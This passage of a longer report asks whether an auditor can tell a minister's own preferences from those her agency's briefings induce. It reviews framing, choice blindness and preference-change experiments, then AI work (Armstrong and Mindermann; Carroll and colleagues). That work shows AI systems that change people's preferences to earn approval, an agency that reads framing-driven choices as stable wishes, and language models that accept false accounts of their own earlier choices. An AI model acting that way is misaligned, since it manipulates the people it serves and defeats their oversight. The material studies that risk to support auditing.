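| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as students with low numbers. Yet both groups would pay more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and about 35 percent more for the rare wine than for the average one. The numbers affected how much students offered but hardly affected how they compared the two wines, a pattern Ariely and colleagues call coherent arbitrariness. Someone who saw only one group's offers would have no reason to doubt that those students knew what wine was worth to them.

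Wine has a market price that students may have been trying to guess. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues also asked people how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. People who first considered an offer of 50 cents demanded about 60 cents on average, and those who first considered 10 cents demanded about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. Hearing the noise repeatedly didn't make the two groups' demands converge, which counts against the idea that people discover their preferences through experience. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes the first decision as an imprint that largely fixes a previously malleable preference.

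An arbitrary question can even affect whether people regard something as a treat or a chore. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2005), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear a professor read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them $2. When the students learned that the reading would be free, 35 percent of the first group wanted to come, compared with 8 percent of the second.

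Later attempts to repeat the pricing experiments had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found only very weak effects of arbitrary numbers on the prices of ordinary goods, and none on the prices of simple lotteries. Maniadis and two other economists then reran one of the original experiments and reported that the replication had failed. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were consistent with the old ones. Failure to detect an effect in a small or noisy experiment is not necessarily evidence that there is none.

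*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) combined the earlier data with new replications and found that the effect generally held across procedures and groups of participants. It also noted that arbitrary numbers reliably influence answers to factual questions, where a replication across 36 samples found larger effects than the original study. The effect on prices is therefore probably real, but the threefold differences among the students look unusually large. Participants also gave most of their prices within minutes of the arbitrary number, so the experiments provide little evidence about a minister's next budget.

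### Would people notice if someone swapped their choice?

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed only 13 percent of these swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes praising a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

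Hall and colleagues later tried it with moral opinions. People in a park filled in a questionnaire on a clipboard, and a hidden patch of glue replaced some of the statements with their opposites. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden could then appear to have agreed that it should be permitted. Depending on the kind of statement, people detected between a third and a half of the reversals as they read them out. They detected far fewer with faces, which is what we would expect if people have firmer views about surveillance than about strangers' looks. But many still defended the opposite of what they had marked.

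Before the Swedish election of 2010, the same group altered voters' answers on political issues so that the answers supported the opposite side. The voters corrected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers. When asked afterwards how they meant to vote, up to 48 percent were willing to consider switching between the left and right coalitions. This study comes closest to the case of a minister whose agency reminds her of what she decided last year.

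In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) extended research on choice blindness to the people whose judgments developers use to train AI systems. Fifty annotators on the recruitment platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. In four of the 20 cases, the next page presented the rejected response as the annotator's choice and asked for a justification. Annotators failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

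One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed a different answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The sample is small. Wu gives a range of 86 to 94 percent for the true rate, but that calculation treats the 200 swaps as independent. The real uncertainty is larger because each person contributed four swaps, and all 18 detections came from 11 people. The annotators also had weak preferences to begin with. Their choices matched the existing labels for these responses only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

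Some participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, since they were doing paid work and had no particular reason to dispute what a web page showed them. Afterwards, 40 percent showed some awareness of the trick, including nine people who hadn't reported any swaps at the time.

The written justifications are more informative than the detection rate. Wu had language models sort them by which response they fitted, then checked the results by hand.

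| What the justification fitted | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The annotator reported the swap | 9.0% |
| The response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The response shown after the swap | 21.0% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice while looking at the other response. They didn't object to the swap, but something from their first decision had survived. Only a fifth clearly cited the merits of the response in front of them. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people invent a new preference each time someone asks.

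Choice blindness is better evidence about memory and self-knowledge than about whether a preference exists. A man can consistently prefer one kind of face and still not notice which of two photographs he is holding. A false belief about an earlier choice can also change later ones, which is more troubling for an auditor. Johansson and colleagues reported in 2014 that when people chose between the same faces again, they became more likely to pick the one they wrongly believed they had chosen before.

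Having a language model keep track of earlier choices doesn't obviously solve the problem. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the opposite response from the one they had picked. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5 percent of cases, but their earlier answer and reasons were still in the context. When the earlier answer was only a label without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. When the experimenter stated the choice correctly but disagreed with it and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91 percent of the time.

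A system that learns from a falsified record may also look reliable. Wu trained models to predict annotators' choices, and swapping 10 percent of the labels before training lowered the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. The same number of swaps did much more damage when they were made on close choices, which were also the cases where language models most readily accepted a false account of their own choice.

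An agency can do something similar to a minister, without sleight of hand, by writing "in line with your preference for Plan B" in a memo when she had asked for Plan A with reservations. If she doesn't object, she may start to defend Plan B. The auditor should therefore check such statements against what she signed, and not treat her silence as confirmation.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

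Choosing can change people's preferences even when no one tricks them. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women students to rate household items such as toasters and radios, then let each of them choose one of two items to keep. When they rated everything again, they rated the item they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower, especially if their first ratings of the two had been close. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something with good features, which people reduce by deciding that they didn't want it so much after all.

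Dozens of experiments replicated this finding over the next half century. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed.

Suppose a woman's true ratings are 6 for the toaster and 4 for the radio, but each rating she gives is one point too high or too low at random. She will rate both items 5 a quarter of the time. If she then has to choose between them, she picks the toaster because she prefers it. When she rates them again, her ratings will average 6 and 4. The researcher sees the chosen item rise by a point and the rejected one fall by a point, and wrongly concludes that choosing changed her mind. She preferred the toaster all along, but the errors in her first ratings hid that preference.

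Chen and Risen showed that this happens in practice. They had some people give both sets of ratings before choosing, and the ratings still moved apart in the direction of their later choice. Choosing can't have caused that movement, so the size of Brehm's effect, and of most of those that followed, is unreliable.

Researchers have since found ways around the problem. In 2010 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between vacation destinations that would supposedly flash on a screen too briefly to see. The screen showed no destinations, so the choice couldn't reveal anything about the person's tastes. Afterwards, people still gave the place they believed they had chosen a higher rating than before.

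In 2021 Hamutal Enisman and colleagues combined 43 studies that avoided the statistical problem, with about 2,200 participants in all. They found an average effect of d = 0.40, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 66th percentile. Choosing does seem to change preferences, though by less than the early experiments suggested.

It isn't clear how long these changes last. Sharot and colleagues later found traces of their effect up to three years after the choice, but the title of the study by Simon and colleagues (2008), *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, suggests that the shifts people go through while making up their minds tend to fade. The changes may be unusually likely to last in a minister, because she announces her decisions, defends them in public, and suffers politically if she reverses them.

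### Why doesn't a consistent record settle the question?

An auditor who finds ten years of consistent directions will naturally conclude that the minister knew what she wanted. The experiments show why this doesn't follow. Suppose two ministers begin with the same vague wish to spend something on road safety. The agency first asks one of them whether she would pay $20 million to prevent 70 deaths a year, and asks the other whether she would pay $60 million. Over the following years, each names the most she would pay for several programs. (These figures are invented.)

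| Deaths prevented per year | First asked about $20 million | First asked about $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | $16 million | $32 million |
| 70 | $30 million | $60 million |
| 140 | $50 million | $100 million |

Both ministers pay more to save more lives, and each one's record, taken alone, would pass every test of consistency the auditor could apply. But a program that prevents 70 deaths for $45 million is far too expensive by the first record and a bargain by the second. The tests can only compare a minister's answers with one another, not with the answers she would have given if the agency had opened with a different number.

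A first choice between plans can set a pattern in the same way. Suppose the minister reads the "kept" briefing, signs the sure plan for the clinics, and then comes to like it more because she chose it. The next year, the agency introduces a choice about libraries by reminding her of the clinics, and she takes the sure plan again. After five years, she has a record of caution. If the first briefing had counted closures, her record might have been just as consistently bold. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, note that people can carry an arbitrary influence through a long series of decisions, producing what looks like a stable market preference.

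### The case for stable values

Most of this evidence comes from people making small, unfamiliar decisions. Someone who has bought coffee every morning for ten years has seen it at many prices, in many shops and under many descriptions. If she still drinks it black, that preference is unlikely to come from the wording of the first menu she read.

Consistent choices are much more informative when the wording varies. Suppose the agency tosses a coin before each of ten briefings to decide whether to count what a plan keeps or what it closes, and the minister chooses the sure plan every time. If the wording alone decided her choices, the chance of ten identical choices would be 1 in 512. Her consistency is therefore good evidence that something other than the current wording guides her choices. It doesn't show that she had a preference before the first briefing, since she could be repeating her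 first decision.

Cost can also give people a reason to revisit a choice. A commuter who chose an overpriced ticket because of a misleading advertisement pays for the mistake every month, though she can correct it only if she notices. Fudenberg and colleagues found weaker effects for goods that people buy regularly than Ariely and colleagues had. But Ariely and colleagues also used ordinary goods, so familiarity alone can't explain the difference.

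Even the experiment with social security numbers contains evidence for stable values. The arbitrary digits changed the prices but not the order of the wines, which fits Simonson's argument that people struggle to judge absolute values but can tell which thing they like better. If this holds for ministers, an auditor can trust a minister's preference between two programs more than the amount she says either is worth. But almost anyone would rank a rare wine above an average one if both were free. The minister's hard cases are trade-offs, such as more clinics against shorter waiting times, which this experiment didn't test.

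The best explanation of all these results is close to Fischhoff's. People bring stable values to familiar, repeated and costly decisions, but they construct many of their other preferences when someone asks. Many of the decisions that reach a minister call for constructed preferences, because her staff can usually handle the routine ones without her. She may have a firm wish to protect rural patients but no view on how many clinics that wish justifies.

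### What evidence would separate the two?

The most direct test would randomly vary how officials are first briefed on a type of decision and track their later decisions. Half of a large group would first see the decision described in "kept" terms and the other half in "closed" terms. After that, everyone would get the same briefings with both figures. The competing views predict different results.

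| View | Soon after the first briefing | Years later |
|---|---|---|
| The first decision fixes the preference | The halves differ | They still differ |
| People sample from mixed considerations | The halves differ while the wording is fresh | The difference fades, but individuals keep changing their answers |
| People discover preferences through practice | The halves differ | They converge where feedback is quick |
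| People had the preference all along | The halves differ mainly in the amounts they name | They converge once people experience the results |

The last two rows would be hard to tell apart because experience and practice usually come together. A researcher could separate them by measuring people's dispositions before they experience a new program. Simonson's view would gain support if those measurements predicted people's first reactions to the program, and Plott's would if they predicted nothing until people had practiced.

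With a single minister, the test would have to compare many types of program instead of many people. The agency could introduce ten new types in one wording and ten in the other, assigned at random, and then present all later decisions neutrally. If the wording of the first briefing still predicted her decisions two years later, her record would partly reflect how the agency had introduced each type. If it didn't, stable values would be the obvious explanation for any consistency in her later decisions.

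An auditor who can't run such a test can look for decisions the minister made before the agency began writing her briefings. Suppose she campaigned for rural clinics as a new member of parliament. Other people's framing may well have shaped that view, and she may have been repeating it ever since. But the agency didn't cause her to hold it, so the auditor can use the view as evidence of what she wanted before the agency influenced her.

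## Can a frame-free preference be recovered from framed choices?

If an auditor can't find any decisions from before the agency began writing the briefings, they have only framed choices to work with. Economists have several methods for inferring a preference from such a record. These methods can usually recover part of the minister's ranking, but recovering the part that the wording changes requires assumptions that the record can't confirm.

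### Treating the frame as part of the choice

In standard theory, a person's choice depends only on the available options. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, let it depend on the frame as well. They write a decision as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. The clinic minister's record then has two entries for the same two plans. She chooses Plan A when f is the "kept" wording and Plan B when f is the "closed" wording.

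Here the options are still the plans that the agency has to carry out, and the wording is recorded separately. By contrast, treating "Plan A, described by clinics kept" as its own option made her record useless as a baseline.

Salant and Rubinstein call information a frame only if it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, as the order of candidates on a ballot is. A matchmaker who picks one man for one woman and a different man for another isn't showing a framing effect, because she is choosing between different couples each time.

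In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) suggest testing doubtful cases by imagining that someone else makes the decision. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for the buyer, so color belongs to the car. If the minister's deputy signed Plan A, the same 200 clinics would stay open, but the wording the minister had read would no longer matter, so the wording belongs to the act of choosing. By this test, an emphasis frame often doesn't belong only to the act of choosing. If a briefing opens with a village that would lose its only doctor, the village loses its doctor whoever signs. The methods below are therefore mostly useful against equivalence frames.

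### Ranking only what no frame reverses

Bernheim and Rangel rank x above y only if, in every admissible frame, the person never chooses y when x is available. A frame is admissible unless there is a good reason to ignore choices made under it. The resulting frame-robust ranking includes only the preferences that hold in every frame tested, so it may leave some options unranked.

Suppose the agency adds a Plan C, which is certain to keep 100 clinics open, and later a trimmed version of Plan A that keeps 190 open. The minister's choices would give the following ranking.

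| Plans compared | Choice after "kept" | Choice after "closed" | Frame-robust ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (200 clinics) or B (the gamble) | A | B | Unranked |
| A or C (100 clinics) | A | A | A above C |
| A or trimmed A (190 clinics) | A | A | A above trimmed A |
| Trimmed A or B | Trimmed A | B | Unranked |

The rule also covers briefings with three or more plans. If she ever chose Plan C from a longer list that included Plan A, the two would become unranked.

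How much of her ranking can be recovered depends on how strongly she reacts to the wording. Under the prospect theory formulas, the wording changes her choice only if the sure plan keeps between 173 and 221 clinics. Sure plans that keep more than that rank above the gamble, those that keep fewer rank below it, and those in between are unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their rule comes closer to an ordinary complete ranking as the inconsistencies in a person's choices get smaller.

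The rule can't produce a circle like the stamp collector's. Suppose it ranked stamp A above B, B above C, and C above A. If a dealer offered her all three, she couldn't choose any of them, because each has another ranked above it, yet she must choose one. If she takes A, she has chosen A with C available as well as C with A available, so the rule leaves those two unranked and the circle is broken. This works only if the auditor knows what she chooses from all three, since her choices between pairs can still run in a circle.

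The rule also never overrules a choice. If the minister chose a plan in an admissible frame, no other plan available to her at the time ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel show that any other ranking with this property ranks the same pairs or fewer. An auditor who ranks more pairs must therefore judge at least one of the minister's choices to be wrong.

An auditor measuring drift therefore can't object to Plan A or to Plan B, so the agency can steer the principal toward either without a finding against it. But the auditor can object to her having moved from Plan A to the gamble and then to the trimmed plan. Each step involves the unranked gamble, so neither alone moves her to a lower-ranked plan, and the auditor has to compare the last plan with the first.

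### When can the auditor ignore a frame?

Plan A would rank above Plan B if the auditor could exclude the "closed" briefing, and below it if the auditor excluded the "kept" briefing instead. Excluding frames can add rankings but never remove them, so the result depends heavily on which frames are admissible.

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if the person misunderstood which options were available. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Some are injured or killed, but nobody concludes that they wanted to walk in front of a car, because they believed they were choosing to cross an empty road.

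Evidence of such a mistake can come from outside the choices. In another of their examples, someone picks one option after hearing both described, but picks the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room turns out to have been too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide to what the person prefers. A simple test of what the person knew may be enough to reveal the mistake.

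An auditor could ask the minister how many clinics stay open under each plan. If she read "200 clinics stay open" and thinks that the other 400 are safe too, her signature on Plan A doesn't count. But suppose she answers correctly after both briefings, knows that Plan A closes 400 clinics, and still chooses A after one wording and B after the other. Then the auditor can't cite misreading as a reason to exclude one briefing and keep the other.

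A misreading would help the auditor only if it affected just one of the two briefings. If she read both figures as "at least", as in Mandel's account, the auditor would have to exclude both choices and would have no evidence left about these plans.

Asking the minister which of her two decisions should count doesn't settle the matter because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, her answer is just another choice. The question also has to be worded, and she might answer differently if it mentioned clinics kept. Her choices can't justify giving this answer priority over the original decisions unless someone asks her whether it should have priority, and her reply would then need the same justification.

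Counting choices doesn't work either. If the minister chose Plan A after nine briefings and Plan B after one, the count doesn't show that the one is an exception. An agency can write any number of versions of a briefing, so it could produce a majority for Plan A by sending more "kept" briefings. A rare frame may also be the best one for making decisions. For example, only one briefing in ten might state both figures, and many people would trust it more than the other nine. That preference for fuller information is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the minister misunderstood the shorter briefings, so those choices still count under Bernheim and Rangel's test.

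### What the ranking leaves out

A frame-robust ranking can also reflect both what someone wants and how they decide. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who considers only the first few options they notice and picks the best of those. The frame is the number of options the person has time to consider.

Suppose two ministers each receive three transport plans.

| | Order in which she considers them | Order in which she prefers them |
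|---|---|---|
| First minister | Rail, road, bus | Bus, rail, road |
| Second minister | Bus, rail, road | Rail, road, bus |

The first minister likes the bus plan best. She picks rail when she has time to consider only one plan, and the bus when she has time for all three. The second minister likes the bus plan least, but picks it if she considers only one plan, and picks rail if she has time for more. Both sets of choices give the same ranking, with rail above road and the bus plan unranked against either. An auditor who kept only the ranking would not know that the ministers disagree about the bus plan.

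The full record does distinguish them, if it shows how much time each minister had. The auditor could then rely on the decisions ministers made when they had time to read everything. This seems right to most people, but it assumes that more time brings a choice closer to what the person wants, which the record of choices doesn't establish.

### From 22 and 65 percent to 39 percent

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires the same person's choices under each wording. Researchers often have only one choice per person. In the study of development officials, for example, 22 percent chose the risky treatment after reading about lives saved, and 65 percent chose it after reading about deaths. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what researchers can infer from such figures about the people whom the wording doesn't affect.

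Their calculation needs four assumptions. The wording must not change what people really prefer. The groups who read each version must be alike, which random assignment ensures, and the World Bank brief reports that the researchers used it. People who would choose the same option under both wordings must actually prefer it. Finally, the wording must move people in only one direction, so that nobody would choose the gamble after reading about lives saved but the sure treatment after reading about deaths.

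Under these assumptions, anyone who chose the gamble after reading about lives saved would also have chosen it after reading about deaths, so 22 percent of officials would choose the gamble under either wording. Anyone who chose the sure treatment after reading about deaths would also have chosen it after reading about lives saved, which accounts for another 35 percent. The remaining 43 percent would have chosen the sure treatment after reading about lives saved and the gamble after reading about deaths.

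| How officials would choose | Share |
|---|---|
| The risky treatment under both wordings | 22% |
| The sure treatment under both wordings | 35% |
| The sure treatment for lives saved, the risky one for deaths | 43% |

So 57 percent choose consistently, and 22 ÷ 57, or about 39 percent, of them prefer the risky treatment. In general, if a share L chooses the risky option under the wording that makes it less popular, and a share H chooses it under the other wording, the share of consistent choosers who prefer it is L ÷ (L + 1 − H).

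Most consistent officials prefer the sure treatment even if the last assumption is false. Suppose 10 percent of officials react in the opposite way to everyone else. They would be part of both the 22 and the 35 percent, so the consistent groups would be 12 and 25 percent, and only 12 ÷ 37, or 32 percent, of consistent officials would prefer the gamble. With these figures, contrary reactions can only lower the 39 percent. The size of the consistent group is less certain, and could be as small as 13 percent if all 22 percent who chose the gamble after reading about lives saved were reacting in the opposite way.

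The assumption that consistent people choose what they prefer is harder to check. Some officials may think the risky treatment is better for patients but avoid it under both wordings because they fear blame if it fails. The formula would count them as preferring the sure treatment. Goldin and Reck acknowledge this kind of problem. Their method removes the effect of the frame the researcher varied, but not a bias that affects both versions equally.

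The result also doesn't directly measure the preferences of the 43 percent who follow the wording. The share of all officials who prefer the gamble could be anywhere from 22 percent, if everyone in this group has an underlying preference for the sure treatment, to 65 percent, if everyone in it has one for the gamble. The data therefore can't show which treatment most officials prefer. If the officials in this group construct their preference when they read the question, there may be no underlying preference to find, and the analysis can't go beyond the 39 percent.

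If people whose choices change with the frame do have a preference, a researcher might estimate it from the choices of consistent people with similar jobs and education. But the two groups' preferences can still differ. Goldin and Reck studied employees whose employer either enrolled them in a pension plan by default or waited for them to sign up. A sizable majority of the consistent employees preferred to be in the plan. The more easily the default swayed employees, the more they seemed to favor enrollment, so the consistent employees' preferences would have been a poor estimate of the others' preferences.

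The main difficulty for an auditor with one minister is that these percentages describe a population, so the auditor cannot use them to determine whether her own choice depended on the wording. Suppose she resembles the officials and chose the sure treatment after reading about lives saved. Of the officials, 78 percent made that choice and 35 percent would have made it under either wording, so the chance that she would have too is 35 in 78, or 45 percent. If she chose the gamble after reading about deaths, the chance that she would have chosen it under either wording is 22 in 65, or 34 percent.

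The one exception is a choice that goes against the wording. Describing the outcomes as lives saved favors the sure option. If that wording moves people in one direction only, a minister who reads it and still chooses the gamble must prefer the gamble. A decision against the agency's wording is therefore better evidence of what a minister wants than one that follows it, but an agency skilled at wording will leave fewer of these decisions on file.

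### Is there a rational minister inside the real one?

When someone's decisions are inconsistent, many behavioral economists treat some of those decisions as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who supports this method, calls it preference purification.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that preference purification relies on an implausible picture of people, in which each person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. Psychologists can study the shell and explain the errors, but economists assume the inner agent's rationality without explaining what mental processes would produce it.

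Their example of what goes wrong is a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and said whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money. The median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. It is hard to see why owning a mug for a few minutes should double its value, so the difference seems irrational, but we can't infer from this that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

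Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, describe bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. None of these would obviously enable a student to work out what a mug is worth, and they wouldn't settle the clinic case either. A minister with unlimited reasoning ability would see at once that the two briefings describe the same plans. She would still have to decide whether a one-third chance of keeping 600 clinics is worth the risk of losing them all, and that depends on an attitude to risk that reasoning doesn't supply.

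Infante and colleagues accept that some corrections are reasonable. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a household that picks the more expensive tariff has probably made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. A sure plan and a gamble have no such objective ranking.

In his reply, Hausman questioned the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. He also distinguished his view from those of the economists being criticized. A defender of purification could add that it requires only a claim about what the real person would choose under better conditions, not an inner agent. People often make such claims, for example that a man wouldn't have bought a car if he had known about the brakes. This defense is good when someone lacked a fact but weaker when they had all the facts,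 because the "better conditions" then have to include a particular wording, and someone has to choose it. As *Permissible preference purification* (2023) explains, the critics think that even a person's true preferences may sometimes depend on the context, in which case removing the context would remove part of the preference.

In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends the rule he developed with Rangel because it respects choices directly and needs no unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind them. This meets the objection about the inner agent but leaves Plans A and B unranked. In practice, the two sides are closer than they seem. Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that rest on a mistake about the options, and Infante and colleagues do not object to correcting the household that picked the wrong tariff. Neither approach gives an auditor grounds to say that a well-informed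 minister's choice of Plan A was the mistake and her choice of Plan B was not.

Sugden gives up preference satisfaction as the standard. In a 2004 article, he proposed valuing people's opportunities, the range of things they can choose if they want to, whether or not their preferences are consistent. An auditor who followed him would check which plans reached the minister, whether she could have asked for others, and whether she could still change her mind. This would catch an agency that dropped the gamble from its briefing or made a decision irreversible, but not one that offered both plans and used the wording to steer her choice, since her opportunities would be the same under either wording.

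### Why more data can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no record of the minister's choices, however long, can separate what she wants from the errors she makes. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system watches what people do and infers their goals. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's biases and limitations.

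An observer sees only the actions. For any set of actions and any reward function, some planner would produce those actions from that reward function, because an observer who allows for enough irrationality can explain any behavior as a bad attempt at any goal. The following five accounts of the clinic minister all fit every choice she makes.

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To keep some clinics for certain | Well, except that talk of closures makes her gamble |
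| A chance to keep all 600 | Well, except that talk of clinics kept makes her cautious |
| Nothing in particular | She signs whichever plan the wording favors |
| To sign Plan A after "kept" and Plan B after "closed" | Perfectly |
| Not to sign Plan A after "kept" or Plan B after "closed" | She always does the opposite of what she wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict the person's every action in every situation. More observations would therefore add nothing.

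Choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could state it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the minister's behavior, and the last three in the table contain almost nothing else. A realistic account of her goals and biases would be longer, so a preference for simplicity favors the absurd ones. Reversing a realistic account also adds very little length. If a program describes a minister who wants to protect clinics and is fairly good at it, a couple of minus signs make it describe one who wants to close them and is correspondingly bad at it.

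This part of the argument isn't a strict proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would do this, but "reasonable" has no settled definition.

People nevertheless infer one another's wishes every day and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make in pursuing it. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that an AI system needs them too because it can't learn them from behavior alone. The minister's statements about her wishes don't solve the problem, because they are also behavior. An auditor who trusts them has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

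The economists' methods depend on assumptions of this kind. Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose consistently choose what they want. If the officials who feared blame chose the sure treatment every time, their choices would look the same as those of officials who preferred it. Bernheim and Rangel make no claim about what people want, but they still assume that choices deserve respect unless the person misunderstood the options. Both assumptions are reasonable, and an auditor can defend them openly.

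Even accusing a system of manipulation requires such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system overrides a person's preferences when it pushes her into situations where she chooses badly by her own standards. To apply this to the "closed" briefing, the auditor must first decide whether the minister's own standards favor Plan A. Under the second account in the table, the "kept" briefing is the manipulative one.

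An AI-run agency that learns its minister's priorities from her past decisions relies on an assumption about how her choices relate to what she wants, even if nobody chose that assumption deliberately. A common assumption is that people mostly pick what they want and that their errors are random. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long record, but framing effects don't if the wording always pushes choices in the same direction. Suppose the agency's template always describes plans by how many clinics they keep open, and the minister usually signs the plan with the certain outcome. The system will infer that she dislikes risk, and every further briefing will strengthen that inference. It may then stop offering her gambles, removing the choices that could have shown it was wrong.

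## Can drift be measured as the change that the organization's own briefings cause?

An auditor may be able to measure how far an agency's briefings have moved a minister's wishes from what they would otherwise be, without knowing what she really wants. This would detect an agency that changes her wishes to match its own conduct. Comparing her current wishes with that conduct would miss the change, because the two would match.

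### Preferences that an AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In the usual model of an AI system that learns from rewards, the system acts, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores each step. In the paper's model, the reward function can change too, because it depends on the person's "cognitive state" at each step, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change both the world and this state. In the clinic case, a briefing is an action, and the minister may score Plan A differently after reading it.

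To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare the AI with one that always does nothing. The AI influences a person if it changes how her states are likely to unfold:

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop)

Here θ₀, θ₁ and so on are the minister's states at each step, π is the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The definition includes accidental side effects, so an auditor doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to steer her.

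### Whose preferences should count?

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then stops, he returns to his old views. Bob now gives 10 points to a step without conspiracy theories and −100 to a step with them. As a conspiracy theorist, he would give −100 to a step without them and 100 to a step with them.

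Suppose the AI tries to please Bob as he is at each step. Over two steps, converting him loses 100 points and then earns 100, for a total of 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, converting him earns a total of 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. An agency rewarded for the minister's monthly approval has the same incentive to change her, because one bad month is worth it if she is easier to please afterwards.

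Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have. The table shows what each would lead the AI to do to Bob, Derek and a news reader. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would make him unhappy, and his AI assistant can talk him into it. The news reader enjoys clickbait at first but then loses trust in the recommendations.

| Preferences that count | Bob | Derek | News reader |
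|---|---|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final preferences | Converts him | Talks him into poetry | Ordinary news |
| Initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Talks him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Preferences the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Talks him into poetry | Clickbait |
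| Preferences at each step, but the AI may not change them | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news |
| Preferences at each step, with the AI planning only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Talks him into poetry | Clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as the right one | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Every set the person could have, none of which may do worse than with no AI | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news |

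Judging an AI by people's final preferences gives it the most freedom to change those people, because their earlier objections no longer count. Standard training for chat models resembles this objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Initial preferences are less safe than they look, because an AI can have a reason to change the person even when the preferences it serves are fixed. The best way to satisfy Derek's initial ambition is to make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then score every step at −10. Initial preferences can also trap people. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would pull him back whenever he began to change his mind. An auditor who treats a minister's earliest order as the baseline makes a similar mistake by counting an honest change of mind as drift.

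Using the preferences people would have had without the AI lets them change at their own pace, but Derek would have kept his ambition anyway, so the AI still pushes him. An AI that plans only one step ahead has no reason to change anyone slowly, but it still has a reason to use clickbait, which works immediately. Treating one set of preferences as the right one works only if somebody knows which set is right, and the auditor doesn't.

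The two objectives that behave well in all three examples do so by leaving people alone, which isn't always best. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has exercised she will want to be nudged, even when she is tired. Both objectives leave her on the couch. Diana's case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, yet most people would probably be more comfortable with the nudge than with the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not show which influence is acceptable.

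An auditor's task is easier than an AI designer's, because the auditor doesn't have to decide what the agency should do. The auditor can still compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and judge the difference later.

### Capping the influence

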